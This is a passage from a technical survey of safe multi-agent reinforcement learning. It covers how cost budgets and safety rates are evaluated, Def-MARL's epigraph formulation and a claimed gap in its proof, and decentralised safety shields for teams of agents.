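| Safety rate per team | 0% | 98% | 70% |
| Worst run | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Feasible return, judged on the mean cost | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Feasible return, judged run by run | 50 | 58.8 | 49 |

Team A always stays within its budget but commits at least one violation in every run. It may be the best choice if a unit of cost is a second of slight speeding, but if a unit is a collision, A is the worst of the three teams by safety rate.

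In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, MACPO's mean cost exceeded the budget on four of the eight speed-limit tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian's did so on one. Averaging over all eight tasks hides these violations, because the resulting costs, 19.3 for MACPO and 10.3 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, are both within the budget. The task on which MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget, a swimming robot with two agents, appears only in the appendix and not in the main text's summary table.

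On that task, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a return of 27.9 and a cost of 59.7, while MACPO had a return of −4.0 and a cost of 20.8. If a policy over budget is given a feasible return of zero, as in the table above, MAPPO-Lagrangian scores higher than MACPO (zero against −4.0) despite breaking the constraint. A developer can avoid this by leaving over-budget policies unranked.

These results may also depend on the settings. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues list an initial multiplier of 0.00001 and an update rate of 0.78. Patel and Truong list the same two numbers the other way round.

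The LaMaSafe results do not specify a cost budget, so the choice of budget determines which method has the highest feasible return. On the two-robot Ant task, HAPPO alone would have the highest feasible return with a budget of 25, because its cost is 22.4 and its reward is higher than SMALL's. With a budget of 10, SMALL would. With a budget of 5, both would exceed the limit, and only a version of SMALL without the violation judgement $v$ would comply, with a cost of 4.8 but a reward of only 5.1.

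Team size matters when comparing safety rates, and a rate per agent cannot be converted into one for the team without knowing which failures coincide. If each of 10 agents is safe in 99% of runs and their failures are independent, the whole team is safe in $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of runs. With 100 agents, the figure is 37%. Real failures are rarely independent. If the 10 agents always fail together, as they do when they share a torso, the team is safe in 99% of runs. If the only violations are collisions between two agents, with at most one per run, the team is safe in 95%.

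### How much a clean test proves

The settings that Gu and colleagues list include 32 evaluation episodes. Suppose a team completes 32 independent runs without a violation. If its true rate of unsafe runs is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{32}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 0.089.$$

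The team might therefore violate the constraint in about 9% of runs. The two drivers at the junction, who collide in 1% of rounds, would pass a 32-round test about 72% of the time. A developer needs 299 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

These calculations concern one trained team. A test of whether an algorithm reliably produces safe teams must count each training run once, however many episodes follow it. Gu and colleagues made five training runs per method, each with a different random seed, and Wang and colleagues made three. Even if all five runs produced safe teams, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe one. With three runs, the figure is 63%.

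### Training curves as evidence about execution

Gu and colleagues present their results as curves of cost and reward during training. These curves show whether an algorithm learns to reduce its costs, but they are weak evidence of how the deployed team will behave.

The developer will execute only one of the policies saved during training (checkpoints), and choosing the one with the lowest measured cost favours checkpoints that were lucky in testing. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all of which violate the constraint in 5% of runs, and tests each in 32 runs. Each has a 19% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is almost 99%. The developer therefore needs a new set of runs to measure how often the chosen policy violates the constraint.

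Changing the rule for choosing actions altered the collision rate at the junction, and it also matters for continuous actions such as speed. In training, the agent usually samples each action at random around a mean, but at execution developers often use the mean itself, which is the most likely action. Suppose the speed limit is 1 and speeds are sampled from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the mean is 0.95, sampled speeds exceed the limit 16% of the time, and using the mean eliminates these violations. If the mean is 1.01, sampled speeds exceed the limit 58% of the time, and using the mean raises this to 100%. The papers that introduced these test suites do not state which rule their evaluations used.

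Averaging across teams can also hide one that exceeds the cost budget. If four trained teams have no violations and a fifth has a mean cost of 100, the average is 20, below a budget of 25. A developer who deployed the fifth team would have four times the permitted cost. Averaging across episodes can also hide rare events within a single team. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the fall adds only 1 to the cost, the same as one step too close to a wall. One fall in 200 episodes then raises the mean by 0.005, which is too small to see on most plots.

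Ji and colleagues partly address this by also reporting how often training episodes fell into categories such as "Strongly Safe" and "Strongly Unsafe". They found that a single-agent algorithm with an adjustable penalty produced more episodes at both extremes than constrained policy optimisation, the single-agent method that MACPO extends. The mean cost would not show this difference.

### A test protocol for execution

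A test of whether a constraint survives the move to execution has to hold the policies fixed and change the conditions one at a time:

1. Choose a checkpoint using one set of runs, then freeze it together with its action rule. Remove the critics and any input or filter that will be absent at execution.
2. Run the frozen team from fresh starting states, which neither training nor the choice of checkpoint has used. This measures the original team and provides the baseline for the other steps.
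3. Train several teams from different seeds and mix their members, which is known as cross-play. Five two-agent teams give five original pairs and 20 mixed ones. Record the cost of every pair, because an average over the mixed pairs could hide one that always collides.
4. If the agents communicate, drop a fixed share of messages, for example 1%, 10% and then all of them. Also drop the same number in uninterrupted bursts, since an agent may cope with isolated gaps but not with a long silence.
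5. Remove an agent during a run. In one version, delete it from the simulation, and in another, leave it motionless where it stopped, so that it becomes an obstacle. Report the cost per remaining agent as well as the total, which may fall simply because fewer agents can commit violations.

Using the same starting states in every condition makes the comparison more precise. The developer should report reward alongside the safety measures, because a team that stands still may have no violations.

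The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in unsafe runs from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 2,300 independent runs per condition. This is often practical in simulation, since training already requires far more experience than that.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of SMALL covers little of this protocol. They measure reward and true violation costs over three seeds, and they remove parts of the training method to see which ones matter. They do not report whether the starting states were new, and they do not mix teams, interrupt communication or remove agents. Patel and Truong's 2026 evaluation of Co2PO also reports the share of episodes over budget. However, their version without messages was trained without them, so it does not replace the fourth step.

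LaMaSafe-Highway would suit most of these tests. A researcher could replace one of the five learning cars with a car from another training run, or stop one in its lane, and use the existing cost rules to count the collisions.

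## Def-MARL and safety decisions made from local observations

MACPO and its successors limit an average cost. Def-MARL (distributed epigraph form multi-agent reinforcement learning), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to meet a hard constraint, under which no agent may ever enter an unsafe state. It also gives each agent a learned safety prediction to use during execution.

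Each agent $i$ has a constraint function $h_i(o_i)$, which is positive when the agent is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The team also has a task cost $l$, which is low when it does its task well. This is the reward with its sign reversed and has nothing to do with safety. If $x^k$ is the full state at step $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} l\big(x^k, \pi(x^k)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i(o_i^k) \le 0 \;\text{ for every agent } i \text{ and step } k.$$

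The theory assumes no noise, so the same state and actions always lead to the same next state. An agent's observation includes what lies within a fixed radius and information that its neighbours pass on.

### Why the multiplier keeps growing

Penalty methods such as MAPPO-Lagrangian lower the multiplier $\lambda$ only when the team's total violation is below its budget. This can't happen when the budget is zero, because the total violation, $\sum_k \max\{0, h(x^k)\}$, is never negative. The multiplier therefore grows in proportion to each total violation and never shrinks.

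At the blind junction, the two drivers average $p$ entries and $0.25p^2$ collisions per round. With a multiplier $\lambda$ of at least 2, they do best when

$$p - 0.25\,\lambda p^2 \;\text{ is largest, at }\; p = 2/\lambda.$$

A multiplier of 10 gives $p = 0.2$, which exactly meets the earlier budget of 0.01 collisions. A budget of zero requires $p = 0$, which no finite multiplier produces. Raising the multiplier also increases the penalty's gradient. At $p = 0.2$, the reward and penalty gradients cancel if $\lambda = 10$, but if $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the penalty gradient is 100 times as large as the reward gradient. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unstable training of such methods to these growing gradients.

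The Def-MARL paper also reports results for a version of the penalty method that uses the largest value of $h$ in a run instead of the sum. With a multiplier rate of 0.1, the policy was unsafe. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the task cost ended much higher than Def-MARL's. The multiplier kept rising in these runs too. Since $h$ is negative in safe states, this multiplier could in principle fall once a team stayed safe throughout, unless the code replaces negative values with zero. It may therefore have kept rising more because violations continued than because a zero budget prevented it from falling.

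### The epigraph form

Def-MARL replaces the multiplier with a number $z$, an upper limit on the total task cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be that total and $h(\pi)$ the worst value of any agent's constraint function at any step. The original problem is equivalent to finding the smallest $z$ for which some policy satisfies both $h(\pi) \le 0$ and $J(\pi) \le z$. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of $h(\pi)$ and $J(\pi) - z$ is at most zero, so the problem becomes

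$$\min_z\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\, \max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0.$$

This is the epigraph form. It separates the problem into training a policy for a given $z$, which no longer involves a constraint, and searching for the right $z$, a single number. The formula subtracts $z$ instead of multiplying by it, so a large $z$ does not enlarge the gradients.

Suppose two robots can follow one of three joint plans:

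| Plan | Task cost | Robot 1's worst $h$ | Robot 2's worst $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At $z = 2$, the larger of the two terms is 0.4 for plan A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C, so training selects B. It selects A when $z$ is below 1.6, B between 1.6 and 2.8, and C above 2.8. The smallest $z$ that satisfies the condition in the epigraph form is 3, with plan C, the only plan safe for both robots. Raising $z$ therefore shifts training from favouring the task to favouring safety.

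Def-MARL trains one policy network for the whole range of $z$ by repeating four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a random starting state and a random $z$, then runs the team. After every step it subtracts the task cost just incurred from $z$, which therefore always shows how much of the allowance remains.
2. It trains a centralised critic, $V^l(x, z)$, to predict the remaining task cost from the full state.
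3. It trains a local critic, $V^h(o_i, z)$, to predict from one agent's observation the worst value of $h_i$ still to come.
4. It updates the policy $\pi(o_i, z)$ as MAPPO does, using $\max\{V^h, V^l - z\}$ as the quantity to reduce.

### Choosing z at execution

After training, the agents discard the centralised critic, so they cannot check whether $J(\pi) \le z$. Theorem 1 in the paper offers a way to choose $z$ without it. Each agent finds the smallest value that its own local critic predicts to be safe, and the team adopts the largest of these values:

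$$z_i = \min\{z' : V^h_i(o_i; \pi(\cdot, z')) \le 0\}, \qquad z = \max_i z_i.$$

The agent in most danger therefore determines how cautious the whole team will be. In the example, the smallest $z$ at which the selected plan is safe for both robots is just above 2.8. This is slightly below the 3 found earlier, but both values select plan C. Every agent repeats this search at every step.

The local critic therefore influences every action at execution. An error in $V^h$ can make a Def-MARL agent choose an unsafe $z$, whereas critic errors in an ordinary actor-critic method stop mattering once the policy is fixed. The rule for choosing actions also changes after training, because the agents search for $z$ instead of receiving a random one. A low violation rate during training does not guarantee a low rate at execution, so a developer has to test the team with the search running.

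### A gap in the proof of Theorem 1

Using the team's maximum $z_i$ is safe only if an agent that is safe at its own $z_i$ remains safe at any teammate's higher value. Lemma 3 proves this property only for the worst value in the team. The proof of the theorem then applies the lemma to each agent separately, which the lemma does not justify, because a policy that reduces the worst agent's risk may increase another's.

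In the example above, robot 1 is safe under plan A, so it chooses the lowest available $z$. Robot 2 is unsafe under A but safe under B, so it chooses a value just above 1.6. Taking the maximum of the two values leads both robots to follow plan B, under which robot 1 is unsafe.

The theorem assumes that different values of $z$ give different task costs, which is false with only three plans. But the same failure can occur with a continuous range of plans that satisfies the assumption, if robot 1's risk rises before robot 2's falls. The agents could avoid it by exchanging all the $z$ values each finds safe and choosing the smallest one they have in common, though this would require longer messages than one number per agent.

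Even with that correction, the guarantee holds only if the policy is optimal for every $z$ and $V^h$ is exact. An appendix shows only that training converges to a locally optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee does not hold when errors remain after training, and that their framework does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays.

### What the local critic cannot see

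The theory also treats $V^h_i$ as a function of agent $i$'s current observation, but the agent's future depends on the full state. Two states can look identical to an agent and still lead to different outcomes, for instance if a second robot is approaching from beyond its sensing range in only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues train the local critic by minimising its squared error, which pushes its prediction towards the average outcome over all the states that look the same to the agent. In the same way, the policy update for a driver who cannot see the other car averages over whether that car is there. A hard constraint, however, depends on the worst outcome among the states the agent cannot tell apart.

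The size of this effect depends on two settings. Zhang and colleagues shift the constraint function so that $h$ is at least 0.5 in unsafe states and at most −0.5 in safe ones. They also require the prediction to be at most $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is a safety margin between 0 and 0.5. Suppose a violation will follow with probability $q$. Ignoring the small part of $h$ that varies with distance, a perfectly trained critic predicts

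$$0.5\,q - 0.5\,(1-q) = q - 0.5,$$

and the agent accepts the corresponding $z$ if $q \le 0.5 - \xi$. With no margin, it accepts a 50% chance of a violation. With $\xi = 0.4$, the value in the main experiments, it accepts 10%. A driver who always enters the blind junction, against another who enters one time in five, faces exactly this risk on arrival.

On a task called Line, in which three robots spread out between two landmarks, the share of agents that stayed safe rose with the margin $\xi$, from 93.4% at $\xi = 0$ to 96.5% at 0.2, 98.6% at 0.4 and 100% at 0.5. The task cost rose by about a quarter over this range. Zhang and colleagues introduce the margin to compensate for estimation errors and recommend a value close to 0.5. A developer can change it after training because it affects only the search for $z$.

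The local critic may also receive less information than the policy whose future it predicts. In the settings listed for most of the particle tasks (simulated robots moving on a plane), the policy network uses two rounds of message passing between neighbours, while the critic uses one. The policy can then react to a neighbour's neighbour that the critic has no information about.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents outside each other's communication network need not agree on $z$, because an unconnected agent does not appear in the others' observations and so does not affect their constraint values. This is true of the current constraint values $h$ but not of future ones. In the particle tasks, robots have a sensing radius of 0.5 and a maximum speed and acceleration of 1 along each axis, and they collide when their centres are less than 0.1 apart. Two robots approaching head-on at full speed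 along one axis need a combined distance of 1.0 to stop, but when they first detect each other they are only 0.4 from colliding. Swerving cannot prevent the collision either, because 0.27 seconds after detection their centres can be at most about 0.08 apart.

A robot must therefore slow down before it can see the danger. Training may teach this habit, because the policy encounters such situations and the critic learns their average outcome. But the habit depends on how often unseen robots appeared during training. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), written by four of Def-MARL's five developers, lists partial observability and changing neighbourhoods among the difficulties of designing safe distributed policies.

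### Tests with and without a shared z

Theorem 1 requires connected agents to agree on a common $z$, but Def-MARL as tested lets each agent use its own. This is another difference from training, where the whole team always had the same $z$. A robot's prediction of its future under some $z$ assumes that its teammates use that value too. In the three-plan example, robot 1 would carry out its part of plan A while robot 2 carried out its part of plan B, a combination that neither has trained with.

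Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on six particle tasks with three robots. They trained with three random seeds and tested on 32 starting conditions. The table gives safety rates per agent:

| Task | Each robot uses its own $z$ | Robots share the largest $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Spread | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Formation | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Line | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Corridor | 97.9% | 98.6% |
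| ConnectSpread | 97.9% | 99.0% |

If each of the three trained teams ran all 32 starts, each rate is based on 288 robots. The rates then correspond to six unsafe robots without sharing and nine with it for Target, and six without and three with it for ConnectSpread. No difference in the table exceeds three robots, which is too few to tell whether sharing improves safety. Sharing slightly raised the task cost on all six tasks, as expected when every robot adopts the most cautious value.

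On Target, between 2% and 6% of runs had a violation, since the six unsafe robots could have been in as few as two of the 96 runs or in six different ones. If the runs are independent, even the 100% safety rate on Line, with the largest margin, is compatible at 95% confidence with violations in up to about 3% of runs.

### From 8 robots to 512

Centralised training limits how many robots can train together. Zhang and colleagues could not train with more than 16 because the graphics card ran out of memory. But each robot acts on information from its own neighbourhood, so a developer can copy the trained policy onto any number of robots.

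A Def-MARL policy trained with 8 robots on Target was tested with up to 512. The test area grew in proportion to the number of robots, so each robot had about as many neighbours as in training. Without a shared $z$, 99.8% of robots stayed safe in teams of 32, 99.6% in teams of 128 and 99.5% in teams of 512.

In a team of 512, a safety rate of 99.5% means two or three unsafe robots per run on average. If violations were independent, about 8% of runs would have none. If they were all collisions between pairs of robots, the figure would be about 28%. Sharing $z$ raised the rate at this size to 99.9%, or about one unsafe robot every two runs. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is larger than the reported spread of either rate (0.3 points without sharing and 0.1 with it), and is the clearest sign in the experiments that agreement on $z$ matters.

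The test shows that the local policy works in a larger team of its own copies at a familiar density. A more crowded area would give each robot observations unlike those from training. The reported task costs are hard to interpret because they are negative (−0.410 for 512 robots without sharing), but the printed formula adds only terms that are zero or positive.

### Comparison with penalties and multipliers

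Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian and with a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. They used the particle tasks and two HalfCheetah tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which the agents share a body. They rebuilt MAPPO-Lagrangian with the same kind of network as Def-MARL, so the network does not explain the differences between those two methods.

Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of these methods and performed the task much better. The Corridor task shows why a fixed penalty for violations can fail. Three robots must pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals on the other side. With a penalty of 0.02, or an initial multiplier of 1, the team left one robot behind because this reduced the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, or an initial multiplier of 5, it ignored the goals. Def-MARL's robots covered all three goals.

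The range of $z$ used to train Def-MARL depends on the task, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the method needed no tuning between tasks. For the particle tasks, they calculated the range from the largest possible task cost. For the HalfCheetah tasks, they trained a team without constraints and doubled the highest task cost it incurred. On Spread, halving the upper end of the range lowered the safety rate only from 99.0% to 98.0%. Cutting the upper end to a quarter of its original value lowered the rate to 93.8%, because the search then needed values of $z$ outside the training range. Doubling the upper end left the robots just as safe but raised the task cost by about 40%.

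In the comparison, Def-MARL also has a safety margin at execution that the other methods lack. It would be fairer to train those methods with a slightly larger collision radius, so that they have a margin too.

### Later criticism and alternatives

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), criticises Def-MARL and similar methods for drawing $z$ at random, which adds noise to training, and for searching for $z$ at every step, which may take too long for real-time control. Their method computes the best $z$ during training and produces a policy that does not take $z$ as an input. Agents therefore need no local critic and share no $z$ at execution, but the developer can no longer adjust the margin after training. They report better results than existing safe methods on particle and MuJoCo tasks.

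*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) keeps $z$ as an input and gives each of two agents a safety critic with memory. Memory can help an agent anticipate a teammate that has moved out of view, but not one it has never observed.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* that methods that rely on learned policies generally lack formal safety guarantees. They use learning only to choose each agent's short-term goals and leave collision avoidance to a controller built from a known model of how the agents move. The controller's minimum separation includes braking distance. For the two robots approaching head-on at full speed, that distance is 1.0, twice their sensing radius, so such a controller would need a longer sensing range or a lower speed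 limit to keep them apart.

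## Shields divided among agents that cannot communicate

In MACPO and Def-MARL, safety depends on quantities that the agents estimate during training. A shield, by contrast, is a filter that a program computes before training from a model of the environment and a safety rule. It blocks every action that could lead to a violation, whatever the policy proposes, and so enforces a hard constraint from the first training step. In a team, however, whether an action is safe often depends on what the other agents do at the same time. A single shield can check all the agents' actions together, but agents that cannot communicate need one shield each.

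### A game against the environment

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) adapted shields from single agents to teams. The model behind a shield can leave out rewards and exact probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen. To prevent collisions, the model may need only the agents' relative positions. The safety rule specifies what must never happen, such as two agents occupying the same cell.

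The program treats safety as a game between two players. The environment presents a situation, the team answers with a joint action, and the environment then chooses any next situation that the model allows. The team wins if it never breaks the rule. The usual way to find the winning actions is to work backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. In each remaining state, block every joint action that could lead to a marked state.
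3. If a state has no joint actions left, mark it as unsafe too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a car moves two cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step. If a wall is one cell ahead, the car crashes even if it brakes, so the program marks that state as unsafe. If the wall is three cells ahead, keeping the same speed leads to the unsafe state, so the program blocks that choice and the car has to brake.

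### Centralised and factored shields

A centralised shield checks the joint action of the whole team. In an example by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, two agents are in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and the agent on the right tries to move left while the other stays. The shield makes the agent on the right stay too and penalises it, so that it learns to avoid the move. If several corrections would be safe, the shield uses one that changes the fewest agents' actions.

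This shield requires every agent's position and intended action at every step, during execution as well as training. If a developer removed it after training, the agents would lose its protection, just as the junction drivers did when they lost their filter.

The computation needed to build a centralised shield also grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore introduced factored shields, each monitoring the agents in one part of the map, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. To cross a border, an agent sends a request to leave one shield and join the next, and it moves only if both shields permit this. Each shield needs less information than a centralised one, but it still needs the intended actions of all the agents in its part of the map.

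Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions in the experiments. One set of tests used four grid maps with two agents each, trained with CQ-learning, which considers other agents only where conflicts arise. Without shields, these agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation. Factored shields also eliminated collisions among four agents trained with MADDPG, a CTDE algorithm, on two navigation tasks. Without shields, these teams collided about 207 times on one task and 14,419 times on the other over 20,000 training episodes.

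Using factored shields instead of a centralised one reduced reward only slightly on most of the grid maps. On the MIT map, however, agents earned a mean reward of 73.9 with a centralised shield, 38.0 with factored shields and 30.4 with no shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention delays at the borders between shields as a possible cause of lower reward with factored shields.

### Splitting the safe joint actions

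Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn a centralised shield into separate ones that need no communication. Let $C$ be the set of joint actions that the centralised shield permits in some situation. The method gives each agent $i$ a set $D_i$ of permitted actions such that

$$D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n \subseteq C.$$

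The product on the left contains every combination of one action from each agent's set. If all these combinations are safe, the agents can choose independently. The method has five steps:

1. Build a centralised shield. If none exists, separate shields cannot exist either.
2. For each situation, pick one safe joint action and give each agent its own part of it as its only permitted action.
3. Take each agent in turn and consider adding each of its other actions. List all the joint actions that this would make possible, given what the other agents may already do.
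4. Keep the new action if all these joint actions are safe and the agents could still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise reject it.
5. Give each agent its own sets in the form of a shield that runs independently.

At the blind junction, the safe joint actions, with driver 1's action first, are

$$C = \{(\text{wait}, \text{wait}),\; (\text{go}, \text{wait}),\; (\text{wait}, \text{go})\}.$$

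The safe set contains every combination of the two drivers' actions except (go, go). If each driver has a separate set of allowed actions, those sets produce one, two or four combinations, so they can never match this set of three. Suppose the method starts from (wait, wait). It can add "go" for driver 1 because (go, wait) is safe. It must then reject "go" for driver 2, because that would also allow (go, go), which is a collision. Driver 1 may therefore go or wait, while driver 2 may only wait. If the method starts from (wait, go) instead, driver 2 keeps "go" and driver 1 may only wait. Melcer and colleagues compare this to giving one agent the right of way.

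The team has lost the combination (wait, go), so driver 2 can never enter, even when the other road is empty. Driver 1 can enter whenever it arrives, which gets 0.5 cars through per round without collisions. If both drivers could see both roads, they would have a separate set for each situation, and driver 2 would lose "go" only when both cars arrived. The junction would then let through 0.75 cars per round, as many as with a central controller, so the loss in traffic comes entirely from the missing information.

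The shielded drivers also do much better than the two identical drivers from the earlier example, who average 0.2 entries per round, because the shields let the drivers behave differently from each other. If drivers with different policies were allowed the earlier collision budget of 0.01, their best choice would be for one always to enter and the other to enter with probability 0.04. They would average 0.52 entries per round, so ruling out collisions altogether lowers the average by only 0.02.

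### Sharing the right of way by contract

The drivers can recover some of the lost coordination through a contract, in which each agent promises something about its own behaviour and may rely on the others' promises. Melcer and colleagues distinguish contracts, where engineers first define the promises and then build components that keep them, from shields, which constrain an agent in an environment that is already given.

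At the junction, driver 1 could promise to wait in even-numbered rounds and driver 2 in odd-numbered rounds, with a shield for each driver enforcing its promise. Both drivers would get to cross without exchanging messages. The total would stay at 0.5 cars per round, and no contract can raise it without further information. The two drivers arrive independently, so only one can safely have permission to enter in any round.

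The contract requires a shared clock. If driver 2's clock is off by one round, both drivers have permission in the same rounds and neither has it in the others. They then collide in a quarter of the rounds when both have permission, or one round in eight overall.

### The proof and its assumptions

Step 4 of the method also checks whether the agents can keep track of the shield's state, which matters when the shield has a memory. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a valve and can observe only the flow of water. An open valve sometimes carries no water, so an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether another agent's valve is open or closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether that valve is open, the agents may lose track of which actions are safe.

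In an appendix, Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce the same rule as the centralised one and always leave each agent at least one action. The proof assumes that all agents derive the same description of the situation from their observations and that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. They show why the second assumption is needed with an example of two states that look the same to both agents. The environment accepts only the joint action $(a_0, a_1)$ in one state and only $(a_1, a_0)$ in the other. Separate shields that permitted both joint actions would also permit $(a_0, a_0)$ and $(a_1, a_1)$, which the environment accepts in neither state.

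These shields use only information that the agents have at execution, so a developer can keep them in place after training.

In the main tests, two agents had to swap places on four grid maps. A single shield based on relative positions covered all the maps. Out of 25 joint actions, the centralised shield permitted 23.30 on average and the separate shields 22.07. These averages cover all the shield's states, including those where the agents are too far apart to collide. The separate shields are more restrictive when the agents are close together.

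No shielded team broke the rule in testing. On the ISR map, unshielded teams with fixed starting positions averaged 12.3 violations per 100 episodes. In another task, the agents had momentum but observed only their relative positions. The shields could infer the agents' motion from successive positions. Unshielded teams with random starting positions averaged 115.7 violations in this task.

The counts for unshielded teams are somewhat inflated, because agents in these tests took a random action 5% of the time and only the shielded teams could block it. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, repeated the experiments without random actions in testing. The unshielded teams' averages fell from 12.3 to 4.0 on ISR and from 115.7 to 69.2 in the momentum task.

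### Agents with different observations

The 2024 paper mainly addresses agents that observe different things, as the drivers at the junction do. The problem of finding separate controllers for such agents is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case correctly. Melcer and colleagues take this result from Pnueli and Rosner (1990), Tripakis (2004) and Thistle (2005).

The difficulty is that there is no general way to calculate in advance how many past observations the agents will need to remember. If shields depend only on the current observation, or on a fixed number of past ones, a program could in principle check every candidate, because a finite model allows only finitely many.

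Reasoning from one agent's point of view does not help either. Melcer (2025) explains in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that an agent would have to consider every state that fits its own observation, then, for each of these, every state that the other agent might think possible, and so on. The 2024 method avoids this by searching for all the agents' shields at once, before training.

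There may be several ways to split a state's safe joint actions into a set of allowed actions for each agent. An agent that cannot tell two states apart may take only the actions that are in its sets for both, and there may be none. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can distinguish the states. The split should then give agent 2, the less informed agent, the same action in both states and let agent 1 adapt. If it fixed agent 1's action instead, agent 2 would have to adapt to a difference it cannot see.

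The method gives this choice to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. There are three kinds of condition:

- Every state has exactly one chosen split.
- An agent may take an action after an observation only if the chosen splits permit it in every state that could produce that observation.
- After every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action.

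At the junction, driver 2 observes the same thing whether or not a car is on the other road. If its shield blocks "go" when both cars arrive, the second condition requires the shield to block "go" when driver 2 arrives alone as well.

Any solution the solver finds is safe according to the model. If it finds none, suitable shields may still exist. They may need a longer history, or the search may have failed because of states that a shielded team would never reach.

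Melcer and colleagues tested the search on a task they call Flashlight. Two agents have to move at every step and can see only adjacent squares. Either agent can switch on a light that reveals the other agent if it is within five units. The light lasts one step and then has to recharge. The 2022 method cannot handle this task because the agents' observations differ. A simpler version of the 2024 method, which chooses the splits arbitrarily, also failed. The version with the solver found shields in every case they report.

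### Shields that keep track of time

A shield with memory can sometimes coordinate agents that observe nothing. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example in which two blind agents must reach their targets on a small grid. Their observations never change, so a shield based only on the current observation would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida state that no such shield can solve the task.

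In their method, the developer writes a script of safe states for the team to pass through. A program turns the script into a shield for the whole team and then derives a local shield for each agent. The local shield lists the points in the script that fit the agent's observations so far, and permits only actions that are safe at every point on the list. The blind agents can follow the script by counting steps, but like the drivers who take turns, they have to start together and stay synchronised. An analysis with PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, found that the agents in this example cannot collide, whatever their policies.

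Yang and Yoshida also tested more general scripts on random grids, with agents that chose at random among their permitted actions. The unshielded teams collided in 73% to 99% of runs and the shielded teams in none. But a local shield can reach a point where no action is certain to be safe. With three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, the most permissive shield failed this way in 41% of runs when the agents could see one cell in each direction, and in 2% when they could see two.

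Even standing still may be unsafe at such a point, because another agent could move into the same cell. A real robot would still have to act, and the guarantee would no longer apply, so the failure rate matters as much as the collision rate.

### Shields learned without a model

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train shields from experience, without a model or a written safety rule. Each agent has a safety function $F_i(s, a_i)$ with values up to 1, and its shield permits every action with a value above 0.5. In training, the method combines these functions into one for the team:

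$$F(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max\big\{D(s, \mathbf{a}),\; \min_i F_i(s, a_i)\big\}.$$

The method adjusts $F$ towards 1 if the joint action was safe and towards 0.01 if it caused a violation. When $F$ is low for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's $F_i$ must be low too, so at least one shield blocks its part of the action. $D$ allows $F to be high for joint actions that are safe even though an individual shield blocks them. At the junction, the method could learn a low value for driver 2's "go" and high values for the other three individual actions. The safe combination (wait, go) would then get its high value from $D$. After training, the agents need only their own safety functions, without $D$ or a centralised critic.

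This guarantees safety only where $F$ is accurate, and $F$ can become accurate only after the agents have committed violations. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has at least one safe joint action, which excludes cases like the car moving too fast to stop before the wall.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and on two layouts of Overcooked, a game in which agents cook together in a small kitchen. The average number of unsafe actions fell to zero during training. On the grid, unshielded agents at first learned to collide immediately, because they lost reward at every step and a collision ended the episode. In Overcooked, the shielded agents earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones. Agents given a large penalty for collisions instead of a shield did not learn a useful policy.

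Melcer and colleagues are not confident that a simple extension to partial observability would be justified. One danger is averaging, which also affects Def-MARL's local critic. If an agent cannot tell a safe state from an unsafe one, a shield with a threshold of 0.5 might permit an action that causes a violation almost half the time.

### What each guarantee requires

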